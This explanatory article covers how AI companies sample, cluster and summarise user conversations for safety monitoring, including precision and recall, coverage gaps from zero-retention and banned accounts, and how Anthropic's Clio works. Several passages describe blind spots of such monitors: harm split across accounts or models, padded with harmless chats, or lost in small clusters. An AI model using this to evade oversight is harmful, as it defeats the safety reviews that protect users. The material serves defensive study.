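# Sampling, grouping and summarising AI users and their requests for safety monitoring

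## What does a safety monitor need to know about users and their requests?

Companies that run AI models monitor their traffic, meaning users' requests and the models' replies, for signs of harm such as fraud, malware or a user close to suicide. They act on what they find by refusing a request, closing an account or retraining the model. Software can scan all the traffic, but trained people and strong models with time to reason can closely review only a small part of it, so a company has to choose which part.

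Suppose a service receives 100 million conversations a month, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and can closely review 20,000. That makes 10,000 harmful conversations a month, but reviewers who read a random 20,000 should expect to find only two. If they instead read only conversations flagged by an automated monitor, they will probably find many more, but they can't tell from those alone how many of the month's conversations were harmful.

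### What to count

A safety monitor must choose a unit before measuring the share of harmful use. A message is one turn by the user. A conversation is a thread of messages and replies. An account is the login under which requests arrive, or the API key (a code that lets a program send requests directly). An actor is the person, group or program behind one or more accounts. The company has records of messages, conversations and accounts, but it has to infer the actors.

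A small slice of the invented service shows how much the choice matters. Of its 91 actors, 90 have one account each and do nothing wrong, and one is a fraudster with ten accounts. Every account has ten conversations of ten messages. Each of the fraudster's accounts has two harmful conversations, with one harmful message in each, and the rest is small talk.

| Unit | Total | Harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
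| Message | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Account | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Actor | 91 | 1 | 1.1% |

The account figure is so high because the fraudster has spread his activity across ten accounts. If the company closes all ten, it can report ten bans, but it has dealt with only one person, who may open ten more.

Published rates also depend on whether they count users, conversations or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) used two automated detectors to look for abuse of the model and requests for toxic content in 777,453 English conversations, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a public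 site where people compare models. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations. These two rates are close because the average conversation in the collection has fewer than two user messages.

The unit of review also limits what a reviewer can recognise. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary alone but alarming beside something the user wrote earlier, perhaps in a separate conversation. Someone who reviewed only single messages would miss such a case, however many they read. To help its model recognise these cases, OpenAI keeps a short "safety summary" of serious earlier context for a limited time, and the model uses it in later conversations.

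### The vocabulary of sampling

The *target population* is everything the claim is about, here all 100 million conversations in the month. The *sampling frame* is the part of that population the company can draw from. The two often differ. For example, most of the ChatGPT traffic used in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) excludes business, API and temporary chats, so the paper's rates describe the remaining conversations. The *sample* is what the company draws, here 20,000 conversations.

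A *stratum* is a part of the traffic that the company samples at its own rate. Suppose one million of the conversations concern chemistry, and the company reviews 5,000 of them and 15,000 of the other 99 million. A chemistry conversation then has a 1 in 200 chance of being sampled, and any other conversation a 1 in 6,600 chance. To calculate an overall rate, the company has to give each chemistry conversation less weight. Zeng and his co-authors had to make a similar correction when they checked up to 80 flagged messages from each category of their word-pattern detector. In the pooled sample, 37.6% of the flags were correct. Weighting the categories by how common each one was raised this to 39.5%. The correction could easily have been larger, since the share of correct flags ranged from 82.4% for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) to 1.3% for hate speech.

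*Prevalence* is the share of a population that has some property. In the invented service the prevalence of harm is 1 in 10,000 conversations. The remaining terms describe how well a monitor separates harmful cases from harmless ones:

- *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. If it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful conversations, its recall is 90%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. At 1%, the monitor flags about one million harmless conversations.
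- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 9,000 out of roughly 1,009,000, or 0.9%.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a hypothetical monitor catches nine in ten of the harmful conversations while wrongly flagging one in a hundred of the harmless ones. More than 99 in 100 of its flags would be wrong, because harmless conversations so heavily outnumber harmful ones. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

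The share of traffic a monitor flags is therefore a poor estimate of how common a behaviour is. In one of their measures, Zeng and colleagues started with flags on 3.00% of user messages. They multiplied the number of flags in each group by that group's measured precision and estimated that the actual rate of mistreatment of the model was 0.90%. This correction removes false alarms but does not account for missed cases. When they checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, they found four misses. That sample is far too small to measure recall, but about 95% of the messages in the collection are unflagged, so even a low rate of misses among them could add up to more cases than the detectors caught.

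### Four jobs for one set of reviews

*Blocking a request* requires the monitor to decide, as each request arrives, whether the model should answer it. The monitor has to run on all the traffic, so sampling matters earlier, when engineers train the monitor and set the score above which it blocks. Both steps require plenty of harmful requests, along with harmless ones that closely resemble them, but a random sample contains very few of either.

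*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind built monitors for requests that would help with cyberattacks. Such requests look much like the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems, so the team included these harmless questions in the training data. Checking every request with a second model of similar ability could double the bill, so they used a probe instead, a small classifier that takes as its input the numbers the main model has already computed while processing the request. In one arrangement, the probe settled the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to a language model. The pair made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. When choosing thresholds, the team gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. In the invented service, a false positive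 rate of 1% would mean about a million wrongly refused conversations a month.

*Finding a bad actor* requires many conversations from the same source. Suppose somebody has 500 conversations with the invented service in a month. If reviewers draw one conversation in 5,000 at random, they have about a 90% chance of seeing none of that person's conversations and about a 0.5% chance of seeing two or more, so they will almost certainly miss any pattern across them. Investigators do better with the full histories of a few suspicious accounts, or with groups of similar conversations from different accounts.

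Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a tool that groups conversations by content. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes one large group the tool found, in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them.

Acting against a person also requires better evidence than counting does. If a company closed an account for every flag from the hypothetical monitor, it would act on about 111 harmless conversations for each harmful one. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting psychological risk factors in a model's replies, warns against using such detections to judge particular users or conversations. Anthropic's staff review a suspicious group by hand before they take any enforcement action.

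*Estimating a rate* requires a probability sample, in which every conversation in the sampling frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The sample must include harmless conversations as well as harmful ones, because the rate is a share of all conversations. The social network Pinterest samples this way every day to measure how often users see posts that break its rules, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). Its engineers sample from the log of what users were shown, using a machine-learning model to make the sampling more efficient, and a language model labels the result. They count views rather than posts, so a bad post that a million people see counts a million times. They also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company that tracked only complaints could easily misread the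 trend.

*Noticing a kind of harm nobody had listed* is the hardest to plan for, since a monitor flags only what its builders trained or instructed it to flag. Reviewers also need to see traffic selected in some other way, including from unfamiliar parts of the service. When Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer desktop, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations that used this ability and looked through the groups for problems they had not foreseen. The method relies on similar conversations recurring, and they say it will not pick up a single case of extreme misuse. A plain random sample can also miss rare harms. If a new scam accounts for 1,000 of the invented service's conversations, a random sample of 20,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none of them.

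The staff have to divide a limited number of reviews among these jobs. If they use all 20,000 on a random selection of the monitor's flags, they will find around 180 harmful conversations, compared with two in a random sample of all traffic. But they will learn nothing about the 1,000 harmful conversations that the monitor missed.

### Users who change and users who hide

So far we have treated the month's traffic as fixed, but users and their requests change (statisticians call this distribution shift). We separate three kinds of change because they degrade a monitor in different ways. Below, *x* is a request and *y* is whether it is harmful.

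In *covariate shift*, the mix of requests P(*x*) changes, while the chance P(*y*|*x*) that a given request is harmful stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service, fell from 24% of conversations to 19% by February 2026, partly because coding work had moved to the API. Anyone who sampled only the chat service would have seen coding shrink while it grew elsewhere. A change of mix can also raise a monitor's error rate even if no user becomes more malicious. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones, so a monitor may start to fail when users begin pasting in whole documents.

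Many users are now programs, usually called agents, that carry out tasks for people. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many models, labels each API key as human, mixed or agentic. Agentic keys produced 76% of its tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). This is a share of text on one platform, and it overstates the share of users that are agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of agent tokens come from cached prompts, so the agents are mostly rereading earlier material.

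By contrast, Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of businesses' AI use had fallen from 9.8% to 6.3% in under a year, close to its share of ordinary card transactions. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. Both findings can be true, since one employee can start a program that sends hundreds of requests. Choosing which unit to monitor is difficult because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into smaller API calls, which Anthropic then labels as distinct tasks. A harmful project could likewise arrive as a long series of calls that each look like routine programming.

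*Label shift* is a change in the harmful share P(*y*) while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. Recall and the false positive rate then stay the same, but precision changes. If harm in the invented service tripled to 3 conversations in 10,000, the same monitor's precision would rise from 0.9% to 2.6%. A new model may cause label shift just by attracting different people. Among the 24 models that Zeng and colleagues compared, the share of conversations with flagged harassment by the user ranged from 0.54% to 7.21%. Most of that spread was already present in the user's first message, before the model had replied. The figures are no guide to ordinary services, because the site's visitors had come to test models and the data do not separate who chose a model from how people adapted their prompts to it. They do suggest that a company should be cautious about assuming that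 a rate measured on one model applies to the next.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(*y*|*x*) itself, where the same request comes to mean something different. A request for a polite text message about a delayed parcel is innocent until a fraud ring adopts that wording, after which it is a weak sign of fraud. (Label shift also changes P(*y*|*x*), but only because the harmful share has changed, whereas concept shift changes the signs of harm themselves.) A monitor trained before the change will keep giving the request its old score. More generally, a score that corresponds to an 80% chance of harm in test data may correspond to a quite different chance in live traffic, and *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* advises against assuming that the two match. Companies also revise their definitions of harm. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its categories and methods develop, so a new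 figure may reflect a change in how harm is measured rather than a change in users' behaviour.

Ordinary users change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the monitor, but some actors change theirs in response to it, by rewording a request after a refusal or spreading their work over several accounts. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting in this way. Random sampling offers some protection, because an actor who cannot predict which conversations will be drawn cannot keep his out of the sample. But he can still decide what they contain. The fraudster with ten accounts had 100 conversations, and 80 of them were small talk. A reviewer who draws one of them at random has an 80% chance of reading something harmless, and would then have no reason to look at the other 99.

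## Which users and requests does a traffic sample leave out?

A random sample represents only the conversations in its sampling frame, meaning those that could have been selected. If the frame omits part of the target population, the rate of harm in the frame can differ from the rate in the population. Statisticians call this difference *coverage error*, and drawing a larger sample from the same frame does not reduce it.

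In the invented service, 10,000 of the month's 100 million conversations are harmful. Suppose the frame omits 5 million conversations, including 4,000 of the harmful ones. The other 95 million contain 6,000, so the rate in the frame is 0.63 per 10,000 instead of 1. A random sample of 20 million from the frame would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 per 10,000, which excludes the true rate, and reading all 95 million would still give 0.63.

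The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

coverage error = share left out × (rate inside the frame − rate outside it)

Here that is 0.05 × (0.63 − 8), or about −0.37 per 10,000. Two rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so leaving out 0.1% of traffic can move an estimate by at most 0.1 points. That hardly matters if you want to know whether 4% or 5% of conversations are about programming. But if a harm occurs in 0.01% of conversations, the missing 0.1% could contain all of it. Weighting can't fix this, because a conversation with no chance of selection is never in the sample to be weighted.

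### How OpenAI's economists sampled ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, set out to learn what people do with the chatbot, and especially how much of it is work. Their main sample took five steps:

1. They started from a stored table of conversations, which was itself a sample of the traffic. Its sampling rate had varied over time.
2. They kept conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and removed several groups of users.
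3. They drew about 1.1 million of the remaining conversations, giving each an equal chance.
4. They drew one message from each conversation.
5. They weighted the messages so that each day counted in proportion to the number of messages people actually sent.

The last step matters because ChatGPT was growing fast. Consumers sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. Suppose the stored table kept one message in 100 in June 2024 and one in 500 in June 2025 (invented rates). It would hold about 4.5 million messages a day for the first month and 5.3 million for the second. Without weights, the two months would count almost equally, although traffic had grown nearly sixfold.

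The fourth step makes messages in longer conversations less likely to be selected. Once a conversation is in the sample, each message has a one in two chance of selection if the conversation has two messages, but only a one in 100 chance if it has 100. The paper's description of its weights covers daily volume but not conversation length. A safety team could therefore miss a single harmful request deep in a long conversation, because it would rarely be the message drawn. The automated classifiers that labelled the messages also received the ten messages before each one, which reduces the problem slightly.

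With 1.1 million messages, chance error is tiny. A topic that made up 2% of the messages in the frame would usually come out within about 0.03 percentage points of that figure. The exclusions are a much larger source of doubt for anyone who wants to use such a sample for safety. The study left out:

- users on Business, Enterprise and Education plans
- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
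- users who gave their age as under 18
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in, who were a minority of users
- conversations that users had deleted
- accounts that had closed or that OpenAI had banned.

The first exclusion matters a lot for economics, since people with a business plan presumably use it mostly for work. The others probably matter less. The researchers counted all messages on consumer plans exactly, then used the sample to split the total into 27% work and 73% other uses in June 2025. This assumes that the excluded consumers divide their messages between work and other uses as the sampled consumers do. Teenagers probably do less paid work than adults, so the true work share may be a little lower, but the main finding would still hold.

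The same exclusions are much more serious for safety monitoring. A company would particularly want to check teenagers' conversations for signs of self-harm, but the sample includes only teenagers who lied about their age or did not give it. Using the service without logging in is an obvious way back for someone whose account OpenAI has closed, and people who do so have no account to lose. Users may also delete the conversations they would least like others to read. A safety team can lose these conversations too. Anthropic, for example, removes consumers' deleted chats from its storage within 30 days.

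Excluding banned accounts is the clearest case. Companies ban accounts largely because of harmful use, so removing them removes much of what a safety team wants to measure, even though they may send too few messages for an economist to notice their absence. If the invented service banned the accounts behind 6,000 of its 10,000 harmful conversations before drawing a sample, it would measure a rate of about 0.4 per 10,000. If its investigators then got better at finding such accounts, the measured rate would fall further, even if users behaved exactly as before.

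Excluding banned accounts can also create a false trend. Suppose a service has 10,000 harmful conversations every month. Each month, it bans the accounts behind a tenth of the harmful conversations whose accounts are not yet banned, including a tenth of those left from each earlier month. After a year, an analyst removes all the banned accounts and draws a sample. Only about 2,800 harmful conversations remain from the first month, compared with 9,000 from the last, so harm appears to have tripled. A company can avoid this by keeping banned accounts' conversations as a separate stratum and adding them back when it calculates a rate.

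### Counting messages or counting users

Chatterji and colleagues drew two further samples from a group of about 130,000 users, and the two can give very different results. One contains 1.58 million messages and was drawn by conversation, so each user counts in proportion to the messages they send. The other contains up to six messages from each user.

A hypothetical service has 100 users. Ninety of them send ten messages a month each, and the other ten send 910 each, for a total of 10,000 messages. Signs of distress appear in 5% of the light users' messages and 0.5% of the heavy users'. An analyst draws 600 messages with each sampling method.

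| How the analyst draws 600 messages | From light users | From heavy users | Expected share showing distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to messages sent | 54 | 546 | 0.9% |
| Six from every user | 540 | 60 | 4.6% |

Heavy users are a tenth of the users but supply 91% of the first sample. Both results are correct. The first is the share of all messages that show distress, and the company needs it to estimate how many messages its reviewers will handle. The second is the average of the users' individual shares, which is more useful if the company is worried about how its users are doing.

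Taking the same number of messages from each user has drawbacks when harm is rare and concentrated. If one heavy user sends 20 harmful messages among 910, a draw of six has only about a one in eight chance of including any of them. Also, Chatterji and colleagues count logged-in users by email address, so a fraudster with ten accounts could contribute up to 60 messages to a sample in which an honest person contributes six.

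### What safety monitoring can see

Safety staff don't have to use an economist's sampling frame, but their own samples have gaps too, many of them in the API. By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and the model's replies in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, though it keeps none for a few functions, such as audio transcription. Anthropic's policy is less clear. Its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, while its *API and data retention* says the company does not retain conversation content by default. Anyone planning a sample would need to know which applies, because reviewers can't sample last week's conversations if the company hasn't kept them.

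Some business customers have *zero data retention*, an agreement that the developer will not store their prompts or the replies after the model has answered. Automated systems can still check each request as it passes. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, and it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Its reviewers could therefore estimate precision from the flagged conversations, but not recall, because that requires a sample of the unflagged conversations, which are not stored.

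Under OpenAI's standard version, staff can't see even flagged content, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, so they can't check precision by reading the conversations either. OpenAI has other arrangements for particular models and customers. Under one, it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted storage for automated review. That sample could help estimate missed cases if it includes enough unflagged requests, but OpenAI's overview of its API data rules does not give the sample's size or explain how the company selects it.

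Zero retention also hides patterns across requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards.

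For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models on every platform in June 2026. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that would let them keep the records in their own cloud storage. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use two of the models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with zero retention. A rate of harm calculated for these models from Anthropic's stored records would therefore cover a different set of customers in July than in October.

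*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) explains that the customer keeps 30 days of prompts and replies and holds the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the records for 15 minutes at a time for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds something, it sends the customer an alert with details of the conversations and alerts Anthropic without giving it access to them. OpenAI's similar system, Private Safety Processing, shows OpenAI staff only the category and severity of a problem.

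These systems can detect patterns that single-request checks miss, but the developer gets only a count of alerts, which its own staff can't verify. Customers can check whether an alert was correct, but OpenAI lets them choose whether to share content with it, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether they must report what they find. Alerting the customer makes sense if a thief has stolen its credentials, but less sense if the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic also did not say in the announcement whether the scans can connect the activity of two customers, which would matter if an attacker divided the work between them.

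Cloud companies also resell access to models. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud company processes the data, and any retained prompts and replies stay in its environment. When they use Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the data. So two businesses can use the same model for the same work but fall into different sampling frames. Under Anthropic's retention rules, records of the use of its most capable models must be kept on all three platforms, but the rules do not specify whether Anthropic staff can draw a random sample from the records held by Amazon and Google.

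Developers see the least of how a model is used when they publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the requests never reach the developer. A company that rents out access to a copy may keep logs, but they belong to that company. If somebody banned from the developer's service switches to a downloaded model, the developer's measured rate of harm will fall even though the person may be doing as much harm as before.

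None of these retention policies gives the share of traffic that comes from zero-retention customers or through resellers. Without that share, and an estimate of how common harm is in the missing traffic, nobody outside the companies can calculate the coverage error.

### Public and donated conversations

Outside researchers usually can't sample a company's logs, so they work with conversations that people have agreed to share. One large source is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to chatbots to people who let them collect the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes a version that covers April 2023 to July 2025 and includes details such as the user's country and a scrambled form of their internet address. Researchers can read these conversations and check one another's work, which they can't do with a company's summary statistics.

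But the people in WildChat chose an unusual website over ChatGPT itself. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a different paper with the same main title, argue that this skews WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, towards technical users. WildChat also has a "non-toxic" release that omits conversations flagged as toxic, which makes it safer to distribute but poorly suited to measuring abuse. Nobody on the OpenAI economists' team could read ChatGPT users' messages, so the team tested its classifiers against human judgements of WildChat conversations. The classifiers might do better or worse on ChatGPT's own traffic.

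Most people in WildChat appear only briefly. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts 4,743,336 conversations from 2,641,054 users, an average of fewer than two each, but 300 heavy users account for 125,495 of those conversations, an average of 418 each. This makes WildChat a poor source for following ordinary users over time, though later work uses it to forecast how new models will behave.

Donated histories show much more of each person's use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays for small online jobs. The participants exported their ChatGPT histories, ran a program that removed names and contact details, and uploaded the rest. This produced 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Unlike a company sample, the data included each person's self-reported age and gender, and the researchers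 could follow the same person for years.

The donors are not typical of their countries, as the study acknowledges. About two-thirds are men, many are students, and all were willing to share their chats for money. Work made up 18.5% of the Indian donors' conversations, compared with the 27% of messages that OpenAI's economists reported worldwide. The study attributes the gap to the donors' youth and the number of students among them.

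The number of conversations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. In Pakistan, coursework made up 33% of women's conversations and 21% of men's, but the 29,451 conversations from that country came from only 206 people, 50 of them women. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people, keeping each person's conversations together. By that estimate, the gap could easily have been due to chance.

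Recruitment rules can narrow a donated sample further. *Bowling with ChatGPT* collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people, who each needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part. The median donor in the four-country study had 60 conversations, so more than half of that study's donors would not have qualified. This requirement suits research on how habits develop, but it excludes newcomers, including people who first open ChatGPT during a crisis.

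Donated histories are most useful for studying harm to ordinary users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the same four-country panel to examine the safety of the medical answers people received, and those people had little reason to hide their questions. Fraudsters and hackers are much less likely to donate their chats. Even if they were equally willing, a group that makes up one in 10,000 users would have, on average, only 0.13 members in a panel of 1,252.

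## How are millions of conversations sorted and summarised without people reading them?

A company can easily sample a million conversations from its own logs, far more than its staff could read, so it may have language models read them instead. The best-known system for this is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024. One model summarises each conversation, a clustering program groups similar summaries, and another model names the groups. In ordinary use, analysts see the names and sizes of the groups without opening any conversations.

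### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose a user of the invented service asks for a polite text message from a well-known courier, telling customers that a parcel is waiting and that they must pay a small redelivery fee through a link. He then asks for a Spanish version and for help with a spreadsheet formula. He is a fraudster with no connection to the courier, but he doesn't mention this.

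Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called *facets*. Ordinary code counts the turns. A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the original version) reads the transcript and answers set questions, such as what the user asked for, which languages appear, and how worrying the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. The model is told to describe the request in at most two sentences, leave out names and other identifying details, and assume neither good nor bad faith. It might write that the user asked for a text message telling customers about a redelivery fee. That description omits the spreadsheet and the courier's name, which is perhaps the best clue to the fraud.

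Another model turns this summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates on a map. Its developers trained it to give texts with similar meanings nearby coordinates. A summary about telling shoppers their orders are late would be close to the fraudster's, even if the two shared few words, and a summary about baking bread would be much further away.

Clio then groups the points by *k-means clustering*, where *k* is the number of groups. The program starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the conversations and their centres:

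total = Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of conversation *i*, and cᵢ is the centre of the group it belongs to.

The result can depend on where the centres start. Suppose an embedding had one number instead of 768, and an analyst wanted two groups from six conversations at 0 and 2 (recipes), 10 and 12 (diets), and 20 and 22 (illnesses). If the centres start at 0 and 22, the program ends with {0, 2, 10} and {12, 20, 22}, which splits the diet conversations. If they start at 0 and 2, it ends with {0, 2} and {10, 12, 20, 22}. Both results are stable because every conversation is closest to the centre of its own group.

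The method also has to assign every conversation to a group, even a conversation unlike any other. It puts the fraudster's summary in the group with the nearest centre, which is probably a group of delivery notices from honest shops.

To name a cluster, Clio gives a larger model (originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet) 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The fraudster's cluster might be named "Write customer messages about orders and deliveries".

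A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40, because the full list may be too long for the model to process at once. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates, sorts every cluster into a category, and renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse. An analyst might then find the fraudster's cluster under "Draft business correspondence", within "Write and edit professional content".

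Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Reading and summarising the conversations accounts for $45 of this, and naming the clusters accounts for most of the rest. At that rate, processing the invented service's 100 million monthly conversations would cost about $49,000. But the estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens. If the average were 10,000 tokens, as it might be for a service with many coding agents, 100,000 conversations would cost about $274.

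### What Clio's accuracy tests measured

The main test of Clio used 19,476 synthetic transcripts in 15 languages. The researchers wrote a list of 20 broad topics, and Claude generated narrower topics within them and then the transcripts. Clio placed 94% of the transcripts under the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was above 92% in every language.

Clio formed the small clusters itself, but the researchers gave it the 20 correct topics to assign them to, so the 94% measures how well it sorts conversations into known categories. In a separate trial, Clio also generated the top-level categories, and the researchers judged the result by inspection. They found most of the groups sensible, though Clio put many questions about geopolitics into a group that also covered fixing technology.

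On a second set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between the 18 topics and partly to Claude's reluctance to write or discuss such material, which made the test conversations worse. The same reluctance would be a problem for safety teams if it also affected Clio's summaries of real conversations.

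The test provides little evidence about rare topics, because its 20 topics averaged about 970 transcripts each. Suppose a harmful topic makes up 0.1% of real traffic, and Clio again misplaces 6% of conversations, with the errors spread evenly over the other 19 topics. The rare topic would receive about 0.3% of all conversations by mistake, three times as many as belong there. Its measured share would be about 0.4%, and most of the conversations filed under it would be harmless.

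The test also doesn't cover disguised misuse. Claude wrote each transcript to be about its topic, so a good summary would reveal the right answer. But Clio could correctly file the fraudster's conversation under business correspondence and give an investigator no reason to look at it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss misuse when users conceal their intent or divide a task between requests to different models.

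Reviewers also read 200 real transcripts, half chosen at random and half from those that Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged, and compared them with Clio's summaries. They judged the summaries accurate for 93% of the random transcripts and 98% of the flagged ones. Most mistakes came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests, although it usually kept the more harmful ones. In a check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in the average cluster did not clearly belong there.

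These are good results, but the harmful half of the sample contained only conversations that existing tools had already flagged as suspicious. A harmful conversation disguised well enough to evade those tools could enter the sample only through the random half. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, 100 random conversations will almost certainly include no harmful ones.

### Fixed categories and discovered clusters

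A company can also write a list of categories in advance and have a model assign each conversation to one, instead of letting a program find the groups. OpenAI's economists did this in their study of ChatGPT. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), the study used five classifiers, one with up to 333 labels, and OpenAI published only results that combined data from at least 100 users.

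Fixed categories are better than discovered clusters for measuring trends. If "asks for medical advice" has the same definition in January and June, and the same model applies it, a rise in its share probably reflects a change in the traffic. With discovered clusters, the share may have risen because the groups changed. In the example of six conversations, the group containing illnesses holds half of the conversations in one run and two-thirds in the other, though the conversations are identical. Clio's naming model is also partly random, so a similar cluster may have a different name next time. Clio can also split one behaviour across several clusters, and an analyst who counts only one will get too low a figure. The accuracy tests do not measure how much the clusters change when Clio runs twice on the same data.

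But a fixed list can hide a use that nobody foresaw when writing it. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they found that a large share of the requests were for prompts to paste into Midjourney, an image generator. Someone listing chatbot uses beforehand might not have thought of one AI system writing instructions for another, and a classifier using that list would probably have filed these conversations under creative writing or marketing.

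The two approaches work well together. Analysts can look through discovered clusters for a new kind of use, define it, and add it to the fixed list. They can then apply the new label to older conversations to see whether that use is growing. But retention rules limit how far back they can look. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, a label it creates today can cover only the past month.

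Another way to compare discovered clusters across two periods is to cluster the conversations from both in one run. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and, in spring 2026, let three outside institutions use it for their own studies. Anthropic ran it on about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and on about 250,000 from its coding agent, Claude Code, for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The METR sample came from the weeks before and after a model release. Clustering the whole sample together gives both periods the same groups, so METR could compare use between them directly.

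Microsoft and Google have built related systems. Annamalai and colleagues describe Microsoft's system for studying health conversations with its Copilot assistant. It removes personal details, summarises the conversations, and then has a language model group them and name the groups. Google's ATLAS also removes personal details first, but it summarises only the information it needs to assign categories.

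### How privacy protections hide rare harm

Clusters can reveal private information even if nobody publishes a conversation. A cluster called "Advice for a village doctor accused of theft" might identify one person. For ordinary research, Clio therefore applies four protections:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
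3. The model that names the clusters has instructions to leave out private information as well.
4. Another model, the *auditor*, scores each cluster's description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

Tamkin and colleagues used the auditor to measure how much private information remained at each stage in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It gave a score of 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the individual summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4.

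That is a small test of the final stage, because 5,000 conversations would produce only 50 clusters at 100 conversations each, the size assumed in the cost estimate. Finding no private information in 50 descriptions is consistent with a true rate as high as 6%. The result also depends on the auditor's judgement, which was right for 98% of 1,237 descriptions in a separate test. About half of those descriptions contained invented private details.

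Discarding small clusters protects people because a description of hundreds of users is less likely to identify any one of them. Anthropic says each published insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users". But rare harm also tends to form small clusters. Suppose Clio processes a random million of the invented service's 100 million conversations, and 1,000 of the 100 million involve a new scam. About ten of those will be in the sample. If they form their own cluster, any minimum above ten conversations will remove it. The minimum number of accounts causes a similar problem, because Clio would discard even a cluster of thousands of conversations if they all came from one very active offender.

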